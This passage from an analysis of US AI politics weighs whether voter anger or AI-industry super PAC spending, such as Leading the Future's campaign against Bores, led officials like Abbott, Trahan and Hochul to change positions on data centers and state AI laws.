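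These promises addressed the complaint that ordinary customers were paying for AI. They were cheap compared with a canceled project, so the companies had a commercial reason to make them even without pressure from officials. But state regulators set most electricity rates, and a pledge made in Washington does not bind them. Opposition kept growing through the year, either because people did not believe the promises or because their objections were about more than money.

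### Did fear change anyone's position?

Abbott's orders are the clearest case of an official changing position because of voters, although they concerned land, water and power more than the conduct of AI companies. In Congress, the most likely example is Lori Trahan, whose preemption plan became more favorable to the states after the election. The way people voted may have encouraged her, but Democrats had also just won the House, so she could ask for more than she could in June.

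There is less evidence that anyone changed position for fear of the super PACs. Governor Hochul softened the RAISE Act a month after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores. The timing is consistent with such fear, but the industry had also lobbied her directly, and she signed the act despite Leading the Future's opposition.

Votes in Congress offer little evidence of whether Leading the Future's money has changed how senators vote. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws a month before the group existed, and it appears to have held no comparable vote since.

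A state legislator who dropped a bill out of fear after seeing what happened to Bores would not announce it, while a governor who gives in to angry voters usually wants them to know. The visible cases therefore probably understate the effect of money relative to that of public opinion. Still, state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, which would be unexpected if a campaign of intimidation had succeeded.
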